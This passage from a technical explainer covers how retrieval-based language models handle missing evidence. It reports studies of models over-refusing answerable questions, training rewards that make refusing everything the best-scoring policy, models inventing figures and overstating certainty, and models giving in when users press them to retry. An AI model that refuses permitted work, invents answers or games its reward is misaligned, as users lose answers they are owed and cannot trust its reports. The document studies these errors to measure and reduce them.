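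Larger models also strengthen claims, and models do it in tasks other than answering partly covered questions. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and used another model to judge whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain. One report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the rewrite gave it as the explanation. Across five models, between 30% and 49% of rewrites changed the level of certainty on average, and most of the models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Claude Opus 4.7, a much larger model than Haiku, changed it in 56% of the scientific findings it rewrote as news.

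Repeated rewriting can increase certainty further. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A system that summarises its passages and then summarises the summaries runs the same risk. In a separate test on whole radiology reports, though, only 2% to 5% of sentences changed in certainty.

Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty only reduced changes in news rewrites from 64% to 42%. The instruction about certainty mainly evened out the errors, so that the models weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them. A more direct check is to compare each sentence of the draft with its source and look for lost qualifiers such as "most", "may", "median" and "listed".

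### How much depends on the judge

In the main results, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored both models' answers, including its own. When Mohammadi had Claude Sonnet 5.5 score the same answers, it found many more unsupported additions to covered parts. For answers written with the instruction in place, switching the judge from Haiku to Sonnet raised the measured rate from 2% to 17% for Haiku and from 8% to 19% for Llama. Haiku's near-perfect result was therefore partly due to lenient scoring.

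Under the default prompt, the second judge also found no clear difference between the two models. The Haiku judge rated 54% of parts as handled correctly by Haiku and 44% by Llama, while the Sonnet judge's figures were 30% and 32%. With the instruction, Haiku scored higher under both judges, by 99% to 87% with the Haiku judge and 90% to 81% with the Sonnet judge. Haiku may have favoured its own answers, but it was also lenient towards Llama's, so the data don't show how much it favoured its own.

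People find these cases hard too. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts of the instructed answers without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with the Haiku judge on 20 and the Sonnet judge on 22. Most disagreements were over whether a covered answer contained an added claim. After rereading these, he concluded that the Haiku judge had missed three strengthened answers and that he had wrongly flagged three close paraphrases. Deciding whether the model had answered at all was much easier.

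RAGAS faithfulness, a common automatic measure, did badly for a different reason. It scores the share of a reply's statements that the material supports, and it counts "I don't have that information" as unsupported. It marked down all twenty replies Mohammadi scored with it, including five he had judged clean.

The pilot is too small to show how common any of these errors is. One person wrote the cases, the scoring rules and the hand labels, and both judges come from the same company. The fall in unsupported claims is unlikely to be an accident of scoring, because it is large and similar under both judges. The rates of strengthening are much less certain.

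### Pressing the model to try again

A user who gets an abstention may ask again. The workplace messaging company Slack warns on a help page that its assistant, Slackbot, is likely to start making things up to satisfy a user who responds to "I don't know" by asking it to try again without new instructions. Slack gives no figures, but experiments show that the risk is real and varies widely between models.

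Lachenmaier and colleagues challenged each reply that models gave to an arithmetic problem. After a correct reply that a problem had no answer, asking "Are you sure?" led DeepSeek's model to reply wrongly in 12% of cases. Suggesting an arbitrary number, as in "Shouldn't it be 36?", raised this to 31%. For Phi-4, the suggestion raised the rate from under 4% to 23%.

But a challenge can also make a model withdraw an answer it made up. DeepSeek's model handled only 18% of the unanswerable problems correctly at first, and 54% on average after the challenges. Asking "Are you sure?" is therefore more reasonable when a model gives a suspicious figure than when it declines to answer.

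Pressure in the first message has uneven effects too. De and Pavuluri wrote three versions of a message in which a doctor urgently needs a pain rating and won't accept an abstention. GPT-5.2 abstained on 18% of the transcripts with one version and on all of them with another. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), an insistent user made two models abstain more often, by 41 and 21 percentage points when the evidence was neutral. But the user was asking the models to confirm a claim, and they may have abstained only because they couldn't confirm it. A confident earlier answer in the same conversation lowered a Gemma model's abstention rate by 32 points.

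That last result fits Slack's advice to start a new chat when a conversation gets long. Slack also suggests repeating the question in a new chat to see whether the answers agree. This is a weaker check because models can give the same wrong answer every time. Slack's best advice is to supply something new, such as the name of a channel or person to search. For West, the manager might add that the hospital had another name until 2023, or point to a later report.

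The application can help by distinguishing requests that add new information from those that repeat the question. New information justifies another search. Otherwise, the reply should repeat the abstention and say what information could change it, for example: "I still have no figure for West. If it has had another name, I can search for that."

### Three replies to the manager

Here are three possible replies to the manager's question, marked sentence by sentence. The model has the hospital table and the coverage note from the better prompt. According to the note, the table may not list every hospital in the region, and other parts of the report may give reasons for changes.

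The first reply invents:

| Sentence | Mark | Why |
|---|---|---|
| North's median wait fell by three weeks, from 12 in 2022 to 9 in 2024. | Sound | The figures are right, and the manager can check them. |
| The table doesn't give a reason, but extra evening clinics probably helped. | Invention | Nothing in the material mentions clinics, and the disclaimer doesn't change that. |
| East now has the shortest wait in the region, at 8 weeks. | Strengthening | The figure is for 2024 and the comparison covers only three hospitals. |
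| Patients there are treated within 8 weeks. | Strengthening | Up to half of East's patients may have waited longer than the median. |

The second refuses:

| Sentence | Mark | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The data is incomplete, so I can't answer your question. | Over-refusal | The table settles the first part and some of the third. |
| The report doesn't explain changes in waiting times. | Unsupported claim | The model has seen only the table, and the note leaves open that the report gives reasons. |
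| Please consult the relevant department for more information. | Too vague | It names neither the missing information nor the department. |

The third is sound:

| Sentence | Mark | Why |
|---|---|---|
| North's median wait fell by three weeks, from 12 in 2022 to 9 in 2024. | Sound | It answers the first part and shows the working. |
| Of the three hospitals listed, East had the shortest median wait in 2024, at 8 weeks. | Sound | It keeps the measure, the year and the limit to three hospitals. |
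| I can't tell whether East has the shortest wait in the region now, because the table ends in 2024 and may not include every hospital. | Sound | It names both gaps without claiming that other hospitals exist. |
| A full list of the region's hospitals with their latest median waits would settle that. | Sound | It describes what is missing without inventing a place to find it. |
| The table gives no reason for North's fall, but two of the three weeks came between 2023 and 2024. | Sound | It limits the claim to the table and offers a nearby fact without calling it a cause. |
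| Other parts of the authority's report may explain it. | Sound | The coverage note supports this suggestion. |

If the manager wants a shorter answer, the model can cut most of this one but keep the limits: "North's median wait fell from 12 weeks in 2022 to 9 in 2024, but the table doesn't show why. Of the three hospitals listed, East had the shortest median wait in 2024 (8 weeks). I can't confirm that for the whole region or for today."

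## Training models to decline without refusing too much

A prompt affects only the request it comes with, and some models ignore an instruction to abstain or follow it even when they should answer. Training changes the model's parameters, so the new behaviour applies to every request. It can also teach judgments that are hard to write as a rule, such as how much irrelevant text can surround an answer before the passages stop being usable. But if the training examples are badly chosen, or the reward for refusing is too high, the model learns to refuse too much, and a better prompt may not correct this.

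The models trained in the studies below have at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial models.

### Examples and rewards

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. In its simplest form, each example pairs a prompt with the reply the builder wants, and training makes that reply more likely. For the hospital system, one example could contain the table, a question about West's wait and the reply that the table has no figure for West. Another could contain the same table, a question about North and a reply that does the subtraction. Preference training instead pairs each prompt with a better and a worse reply, and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse.

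In reinforcement learning, the builder supplies a scoring rule instead of finished replies. A common method called GRPO has the model write several replies to each question, scores them, and makes the replies that beat the group's average more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) shows why abstaining and inventing an answer need different scores. If the model writes one abstention and one made-up answer and both score −1, neither beats the average and the model learns nothing from them. If the abstention scores 0 instead, it beats the average, so training makes abstaining more likely.

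A model may not apply what it learns about abstaining to other subjects. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work showing that abstention learned from examples generalises poorly and that fine-tuning can even weaken abstention, as it did when Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B.

### Which questions the examples should refuse

R-tuning, a well-known method, finds questions the model gets wrong and trains it to reply "I don't know" to them. This teaches the model the limits of its memory, but a system that answers from retrieved passages needs to detect when those passages don't contain the answer.

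In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen models on Chinese questions and Llama models on English ones, mostly using versions with about 7 billion parameters. They first sampled 16 answers to each question without providing any passages, to find out which questions each model could already answer. Then they added passages, some useful and some not.

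Irrelevant passages made the models refuse more. Qwen2.5-7B refused none of the questions it could answer from its training when given no passages, but refused 35.5% of them when given ten irrelevant ones.

Irrelevant passages also made the models' confidence a less reliable guide to their accuracy. In one test, the researchers measured confidence as the share of sampled answers that agreed. They compared it with accuracy using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the two, where 0 is perfect. On the English questions, the score worsened from 0.127 without passages to 0.192 with ten irrelevant ones, but improved to 0.026 when one of the ten was useful. The models were good at identifying a useful passage but became overconfident when all the passages were irrelevant.

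The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B in several ways, including R-tuning and in-context fine-tuning, which puts passages into the training prompts. The last two columns show the results when one of the ten passages contained the answer.

| Training | Known questions refused, no useful passage | All questions refused, no useful passage | All questions refused, one useful passage | Answered correctly, one useful passage |
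|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 36.3% | 0% | 86.3% |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | 71.7% | 7.0% | 79.3% |
| In context, irrelevant passages only | 27.0% | 42.3% | 23.0% | 64.3% |
| In context, useful passages only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 82.7% |
| In context, both kinds of training | 2.0% | 6.0% | 0% | 82.7% |

The final column is the accuracy of the attempted answers multiplied by the share of questions attempted. The study's own overall score is more lenient because it gives credit for some refusals even when a passage contains the answer.

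Zhou and colleagues conclude that R-tuning makes over-refusal worse and in-context fine-tuning eases it. They count a refusal as excessive if the model could have answered from memory, but a system confined to its data should refuse when none of the ten passages contains the answer. By that standard, R-tuning has the best result in the second column, but it also refused 7% of the questions whose answers were in a passage. A model trained only on useful passages never refused.

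Training on irrelevant passages alone did the most damage when a useful passage was present. The model had learned to answer only if it remembered the answer, so it refused 23% of the questions even when the passage contained the answer. A model trained this way might do even worse on questions about hospital waiting times, because it remembers almost no waiting times.

Zhou and colleagues propose a remedy that works outside the model. It measures the model's uncertainty without passages and how much the passages change it, then uses both measurements to choose whether to rely on memory, use the passages or abstain. When the model trained on irrelevant passages was given ten irrelevant passages, refusals of known questions fell from 46.2% with a single uncertainty threshold to 17.6% with this method. Overall accuracy rose from 67.3% to 72.9%. A system confined to its data can't use the method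 unchanged, because some of the extra answers come from the model's memory.

### Trust-Align

*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) introduces Trust-Align, which trains models to decline when the retrieved passages don't support an answer. It treats a question as answerable if the passages support at least one of the claims in the known answer. The researchers combined about 10,000 questions with different sets of passages to make about 70,000 prompts. For the unanswerable prompts, they chose passages that resembled the supporting passages but didn't contain the answer.

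They then had a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B answer these prompts and collected its mistakes. It answered 13,067 prompts it should have refused and refused 8,786 it could have answered. From about 41,000 faulty replies, including wrong answers and bad citations, they kept the worst 19,000 and paired each with a good reply for preference training, so the data contains examples of both invented answers and needless refusals.

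The trained models beat competing methods in 26 of 27 combinations of model and test set on the developers' own score, which combines correct refusals, accuracy and citations. Accuracy improved for all nine models on one test set, but for only five on another and two on the third. Song and colleagues think some untrained models scored well by using remembered facts.

### When refusing everything is the best policy

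Suppose a builder trains a model on 100 questions about hospital reports, and the retrieved rows contain the answers to only 70 of them. Early in training, the model gets 40% of those 70 right when it tries, and any answer to the other 30 is wrong. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1.

If the model answers everything, it gets 28 questions right and 72 wrong, for a total of −44. Even if it could perfectly separate the two groups, answering the 70 and declining the 30, it would get 28 right and 42 wrong, for a total of −14. Refusing everything scores 0, so it is the best policy.

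Now suppose the builder also deducts a point for refusing a question that the rows do answer.

| Policy | Original reward | With the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | −44 | −44 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | −70 |
| Answer the 70 and decline the 30 | −14 | −14 |

This change makes the desired policy the best one. It requires labels showing which questions the material answers, but a builder who makes the examples by adding and removing rows already has those labels.

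A more accurate model would also avoid the problem. *TIAR* (2026) gives the general rule for the original reward. If the model answers correctly with probability p, an attempt scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining scores higher whenever p is below 0.5. Practice could raise p above 0.5, but a model that has stopped answering gets none. Once every reply in a group is a refusal with the same score, none beats the average, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. *KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap" and found that a model can fall into it early in training, before it has explored correct answers.

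The size of the penalties also affects how much a model abstains. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites an experiment in which excessive abstention was temporary under one penalty but spread to every question under a harsher one.

Some methods adjust the reward for refusing during training. TIAR sets it at 1 − 2p, where p is the model's success rate on the question, so refusing a question the model always gets right loses a point and refusing one it always gets wrong earns a point. The method in *To Answer or to Abstain* estimates the model's success rate on each question beforehand, then lowers the reward for refusing if the model starts refusing too often. Both methods can reward a refusal when the passages contain the answer but the model usually gets the question wrong. Labels based on the passages are a better guide to when a system confined to its data should refuse.

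A model doesn't always learn the policy that would maximize its reward. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), an abstention earned as much as a correct answer, so refusing every question would have earned the maximum reward. The trained Qwen3-8B instead abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. According to the paper, this was the easiest way to earn the reward without changing the model's behaviour much. A builder should therefore calculate which policy the reward favours before training, but also monitor the refusal rate during training.

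### GRACE

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, train a model to judge first whether the passages are sufficient. It then either quotes the supporting evidence and answers, or marks the evidence as insufficient. The reward has three stages, and the model must pass each one to reach the next:

1. **Format:** 0.5 points for following the required layout. A reply that breaks it scores 0 and goes no further.
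2. **Decision:** 1 point for correctly judging whether the passages are sufficient. A wrong decision leaves the reply with only its 0.5 points.
3. **Content:** extra credit when the passages are sufficient and the model says so. One part depends on how closely the quoted evidence matches the sentences that human annotators marked, the other on how closely the answer matches the known one.

A correct abstention therefore earns 1.5 points, a correct answer earns more, and refusing an answerable question earns only 0.5. The researchers also made half of the training questions answerable and half unanswerable. Refusing everything then averages 1 point per question. Answering everything averages 1 point plus half the usual content credit, so even a model that can't yet tell the two cases apart doesn't score better by refusing.

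Both content checks use ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. It gives partial credit for nearly correct quotations, which helps the model learn, but it works poorly for numbers. If the right answer is "9 weeks" and the model writes "11 weeks", the answer gets half the credit because half the words match. For the hospital table, a builder should compare the numbers directly.

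The training data included 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2,593 from QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. The researchers retrieved passages in five ways, then either inserted the supporting passage or replaced it with a distracting one. This worked better than pairing some questions with only supporting passages and others with only distracting ones. On HotpotQA, that simpler method lowered correct abstention from 66.2% to 59.8% and the score for quoting the right evidence from 70.4 to 45.4.

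The table shows the share of answerable questions each model got right and the share of unanswerable ones on which it admitted the gap.

| Model | QASPER, answerable | QASPER, unanswerable | HotpotQA, answerable | HotpotQA, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 70.6% | 30.7% | 27.4% | 89.2% |
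| Llama 3.1 8B with GRACE | 70.1% | 74.5% | 88.9% | 44.6% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 41.2% | 80.9% | 44.6% | 67.2% |
| Trust-Align 8B | 9.7% | 97.6% | 22.6% | 88.7% |

On QASPER, GRACE greatly improved abstention with little harm to the answers. But when Qwen received the correct evidence for every QASPER question, it got 83.6% right without the training and 76.4% with it. On HotpotQA, a Llama model that had refused too much refused too little after training. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

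When GRACE marks the evidence as insufficient, it may still give an answer from memory, which the reward doesn't score. The user could then see a disclaimer followed by a waiting time for West. If the system must stay within its data, the application should discard that answer.

Both kinds of training example can be made harder. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) points out that a model can earn a reward more easily by abstaining when evidence is insufficient than by recognising sufficient evidence and answering correctly. It therefore adds irrelevant passages to sufficient ones, so that the model learns to answer despite them. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* trains a model on the point at which a growing chain of evidence becomes sufficient. For the question about North's fall,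 a builder could make one example with only the 2022 figure and another with both figures, each surrounded by rows for other hospitals.

### Abstain-R1

A GRACE model gets the same credit for a vague abstention as for a specific one. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, also reward the model for explaining what is missing. Every correctly formatted reply earns 1 point, and the rest depends on the question:

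| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong or made-up answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" with a wrong explanation or none | −1 | 0.3 |

A small language model checks each explanation against a reference written by DeepSeek-V3. On 174 explanations for maths questions, it was stricter than OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model. It rejected 94 explanations that o4-mini accepted, and accepted only 2 that o4-mini rejected. This strictness makes it hard to earn the reward with a vague explanation, but it also means many good explanations get only 0.3.

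The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples from a range of subjects. In most of the sources, half the examples were unanswerable. They then used reinforcement learning on maths questions, about 30% of them unanswerable. In one of these, the model has to find x² + y but nothing defines y.

The deduction for refusing an answerable question matters most when the model is uncertain whether a question is answerable. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to the question being answerable and, if it is, has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Answering earns 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points on average. Without the deduction, refusing with a good explanation earns 0.4 points, so refusing is better. With the deduction, refusing earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points, so answering is better.

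The researchers' results fit this calculation:

| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused and explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| The same, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Abstain-R1, no deduction | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Abstain-R1, half a point deducted | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
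| Abstain-R1, one point deducted | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, untrained, with five examples in the prompt | 70.8% | 15.0% | 66.2% | 60.1% |

The one-point deduction cut false refusals from 36.2% to 20.4%, but it also lowered correct refusals from 82.4% to 68.1%. Liang and colleagues say that the gains don't reduce accuracy on answerable questions, which is true compared with the untrained model. But the model trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, about ten points more than the finished Abstain-R1, so learning to abstain limited how much Abstain-R1 improved on them.

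The examples in the prompt raised the small model's refusals of unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2% without any training. With the same kind of prompt, the larger model refused almost as many of these questions as Abstain-R1 did and answered far more questions correctly. Training a small model is therefore most attractive when a larger one would be too slow or expensive.

### How the trained models did in an independent test

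*DeclineCraft* tested two Trust-Align models and Abstain-R1 on its Minecraft questions, with one search per question. Trust-Align 3B abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the Qwen2.5-3B model it came from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

| Model | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% |
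| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained, with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 87.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | 83.3% | 95.7% |

All three trained models abstained more and attempted less than the models they came from. None clearly improved on the best trade-offs between abstaining and attempting among the 40 other configurations in the study. Trust-Align 3B answered only 22.7% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 49.1% for the model it came from, and the 7B version answered 24.5% correctly, compared with 57.9%. Both were about as accurate as before on the questions they attempted, so the loss came mainly from refusing.

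The test didn't closely match the training. *DeclineCraft* lets models answer from memory, while Trust-Align teaches them to refuse unless the documents contain the answer. The Trust-Align models were also given an unfamiliar prompt. These differences probably explain some of the refusals, but not most of them. Trust-Align 3B declined 56.4% of the answerable questions, but only 9.0% came without their source passage. The model therefore refused at least 47% of all the answerable questions despite having the source passage.

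Zhao and colleagues' results agree with those of *DeclineCraft*. They counted a question as answerable only if the search had retrieved the evidence, and they used Trust-Align's original prompt with a few added examples. Trust-Align 3B still got only 41.2% and 44.6% of the answerable questions right. Zhao and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but *DeclineCraft* had no trained model of its own in the comparison. Trust-Align's better results in its developers' tests came mostly from the same three question sets that supplied its training data.

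Abstain-R1 did better, although Liang and colleagues trained it without retrieved passages. Its headline gain was 52 points in correct abstention rate over the untrained model with the ordinary prompt, but 40 of those points came from Abstain-R1's prompt. Training added the other 12 and reduced attempts at answerable questions by 2.8 points. On the test's 300 unanswerable and 700 answerable questions, that means about 36 more correct abstentions and 20 fewer attempts, a tradeoff many builders would accept.

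*DeclineCraft* didn't include GRACE, which has the most balanced results of the three methods in tests by GRACE's developers. A builder who wants to try GRACE should first give the untrained model the same prompt and a few examples, then test it on pairs of questions with and without the row needed to answer. If the model still invents figures or refuses to subtract figures that are in the data, the builder can train it on pairs of the same kind, holding back some hospitals and question types to test what it has learned.

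## Measuring invention and over-refusal together

A new prompt, a different search tool or a round of training can reduce invention but increase over-refusal, or the reverse, so a builder has to measure both errors before and after every change. The test set has to include questions the system should decline to answer, and the scores have to be ones that a system can't raise by always answering or always refusing.

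### Building the test set

The hospital table can supply every kind of question the set needs.

| Kind of question | Example | Right reply |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | What was North's median wait in 2024? | 9 weeks |
| Derivable | How far did North's wait fall from 2022 to 2024? | Three weeks |
| Partly covered | How far did East's wait fall from 2022 to 2024, and why? | Two weeks; the table gives no reason |
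| Near miss | What was East's median wait in 2023? | The table has no figure for that year |
| Justified "no" | Did any of the three hospitals have a median wait over 20 weeks in 2024? | No |

A test set needs some questions whose answers must be worked out from the data. Without them, it would miss the over-refusal of a model that copies figures but won't subtract, because that model could still answer every question whose answer is stated and decline every near miss. When the data covers only part of a question, the builder should mark each part and count it separately in the totals. Some questions whose correct answer is "no" also need a matching version with incomplete evidence. Together, the two versions test whether a model says "no" too readily (over-closure) or won't say it when the evidence is complete (under-closure).

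A *near miss* is a question whose topic the material covers but whose answer it lacks. A model can decline a question about football because a hospital report doesn't mention football, but it has to read closely to decline a near miss. *SURE-RAG* (2026), a method for checking whether passages justify an answer, lists several ways on-topic passages fall short. They may supply only one step of the reasoning, support only part of the answer, contradict each other, or mention the right subject without the fact needed. An article about West's new surgical ward would be an example of the last kind. *CLADE* (2026) describes another, an accurate passage that points toward the answer but is too coarse to give it, which is enough to stop a model from abstaining. If the report gives a median of 10 weeks for the whole region, a model may give 10 weeks as West's median.

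*How do we evaluate a model’s ability to express uncertainty*, from hamel.dev, suggests starting with roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, and adds that variety and difficulty matter more than the exact ratio. Chen and colleagues used 300 of each. Thirty unanswerable questions would be enough to spot a model that invents answers half the time, but too few to show that invention is rare. A model that invents answers to 9.5% of such questions would still invent none in a set of 30 about one time in 20.

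### Why each error needs its own rate

The two basic rates have different denominators:

invention rate = unanswerable questions that the system answers / all unanswerable questions

over-refusal rate = answerable questions that the system declines / all answerable questions.

*DeclineCraft* counts a premise denial as a failure to abstain correctly even if the denial is true, so its correct abstention rate is stricter than one minus the invention rate.

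Suppose three systems each receive the same 100 questions about hospital reports, and the material answers 70 of them. System A attempts all 100, B attempts 40 and C attempts 68. Their replies break down like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right | 63 | 38 | 62 |
| Answerable: wrong | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Answerable: declined | 0 | 31 | 6 |
| Unanswerable: answered | 30 | 1 | 4 |
| Unanswerable: declined | 0 | 29 | 26 |
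| **Over-refusal rate** | 0% | 44% | 9% |
| **Invention rate** | 100% | 3% | 13% |

Several common summaries of these results would mislead. A ranks first on overall accuracy, with 63 right answers to C's 62, even though it invented an answer to every question it should have declined. B ranks first on accuracy over attempted questions, with 95% to C's 91%, but it refused nearly half the questions it could have answered. The overall share of refusals would also mislead. C declined 32 questions, close to the ideal of 30, but a system that declined 30 at random would match the ideal exactly while refusing, on average, 21 answerable questions and answering 21 unanswerable ones.

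### Putting a price on wrong answers

To choose one system, a builder has to combine the two rates, which requires deciding how bad a wrong answer is. A simple score gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −k for a wrong answer, whether the model invented it or misread the table.

| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 63 − 37k | **63** | 26 | −48 | −270 |
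| B: 38 − 2k | 38 | 36 | 32 | **20** |
| C: 62 − 6k | 62 | **56** | **44** | 8 |

A scores highest only when k, the penalty for a wrong answer, is below 1/31, or about 0.03. Above that, C scores highest until k reaches 6, where C and B both score 26. At k = 3, A scores below 0, which is what a system that refuses everything would score.

To choose k, the builder can ask how many right answers would make up for one wrong answer. If a manager checks every figure against the report, one may be enough. If the figures go straight into a published document, nine may be too few.

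The ranking also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose 95 of every 100 real users' questions are answerable instead of 70, and each system behaves as before on each type. At k = 9, C would then score about 54 and B about 38, so C would win instead of B. An even split is fine for measuring the two rates, but the builder should weight them by the mix in real use before combining them into a score.

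Under this scoring, a needless refusal misses the point an answer might have earned but carries no further penalty. That favors B, because it ignores the risk that B's users may give up and go elsewhere. If each needless refusal also lost a point, C would lead even at k = 9, with 2 points to B's −11.

### When an answer is worth the risk

The same scoring rule determines when a system should answer. Suppose a model has a probability p of being right. If it answers, it gains 1 point with probability p and loses k points with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is

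p − k(1 − p).

An abstention scores 0. Answering is therefore better when p − k(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to

p > k/(1 + k).

For wrong-answer penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points, the confidence thresholds for answering are 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer when the penalty is 3 points but abstain when it is 9.

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, so even a wild guess is worth making. Most popular tests reward guessing in this way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because the grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

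Kalai and colleagues, all but one of them at OpenAI, found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model mark replies out of 10, but its instructions may still favour guessing. "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, as a poor reply that doesn't help the user, while a fair reply containing made-up facts scores 5 or 6.

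The 2025 paper proposes stating the penalty in the question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, which is the break-even rule solved for the penalty. The paper lists a penalty of 2 points for a 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. A builder who copied the 2 would set a threshold of 67%.

The later paper by Kalai and colleagues uses the correct figure and tests the idea on four models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Stating a one-point penalty raised GPT-5's score under that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain every time.

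Stating the rule can also reverse a ranking. On the usual version of SimpleQA, o4-mini beat GPT-5-mini by guessing, with 20.6% of answers right to 16.0%. When the instructions told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini led by 21.8% to 20.2%. With k = 1, GPT-5-mini would also have won on the usual version, by about 51 points per hundred questions, because it gave far fewer wrong answers.

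At least one leading laboratory penalizes wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a public report on the model's abilities and risks, which uses a "net score" that gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, as in the k = 1 column of the scorecard. This discourages wild guesses, but a net score of 40 could mean 40 right answers and no wrong ones, or 70 right and 30 wrong. To judge over-refusal, a reader needs the separate counts and a record of which questions had an answer in the material.

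### Gaps in the collection

The break-even rule covers only whether an answer is correct, but a grounded system also has to get its answers from the data. A model that answers correctly from its training would pass a 90% threshold even if the retrieved material doesn't contain the answer. A test can detect this by including questions whose answers are missing from the collection and counting any answer to them as a failure, even a correct one.

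Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, ran such a test on three commercial products. They took 1,000 short factual questions, collected one web page for each, and loaded the same pages into services from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. When they checked the pages, they found that 18 accidentally lacked the answer, and they kept the matching questions as "canaries". They ran the whole set through each product three times, which gave 54 attempts per product at the canary questions.

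| Product | Right, all questions | Right, when it answered | Declined | Gap questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, with Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 97.0% | 0.2% | 98.1% |
| OpenAI, with GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 98.0% | 3.3% | 22.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6% | 97.5% | 11.1% | 16.7% |

The products were almost equally accurate when they answered, but they differed in what they did without evidence. Google's answered 53 of the 54 gap attempts, and 33 of those answers were true. Ordinary accuracy counts those 33 as correct, even though the product ignored its instructions by answering. The researchers suspect that the same habit would lead it to make up answers about private documents, where the model has no correct answer to recall, but they didn't test that.

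The penalty changed the order here too. OpenAI's product led at every penalty from 1 to 9, but Google's came second at k = 1 and last at k = 9, changing places with CustomGPT.ai's. A combined score can still hide a serious fault if the test contains few gaps. At the researchers' main setting of k = 4, Google's product lost only about 0.07 points out of a possible 1 for answering nearly every gap question, because those questions made up less than 2% of the test.

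All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which has an interest in a measure that favours caution. They disclose this, have released their logs, and report that their own product came last of the three at k = 4. They instructed the OpenAI and Google products to decline when the collection lacked the answer, but not CustomGPT.ai's, because its platform doesn't accept a separate instruction with each request. Its low rate on the gaps is more impressive without that instruction, but the difference in prompts makes the products harder to compare. CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI also differed by only one question on the gaps (3 against 4), which could easily be chance. The large difference between Google's product and the other two is reliable for these versions, which ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Newer models have since replaced all three.

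A builder can deliberately create gaps in the data, as Chandradevan and colleagues did by deleting every passage that could answer a question, and should create far more than 18.

#### Refusals that start with the search

CustomGPT.ai's product also declined 289 times to answer questions whose answers were in the collection. In 258 of those cases, its search had returned no sources. The user got no answer, but the search had failed and the model was right to abstain. In the other 31 cases, the search returned sources that may or may not have contained the answer.

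Each test question therefore needs one label for whether the collection contains the answer and another for whether the material retrieved in that run contained it. With both labels, evaluators can distinguish refusals caused by a failed search from over-refusals, and wrong answers caused by a poor search from those caused by misreading.

### Six ways for evidence to fail

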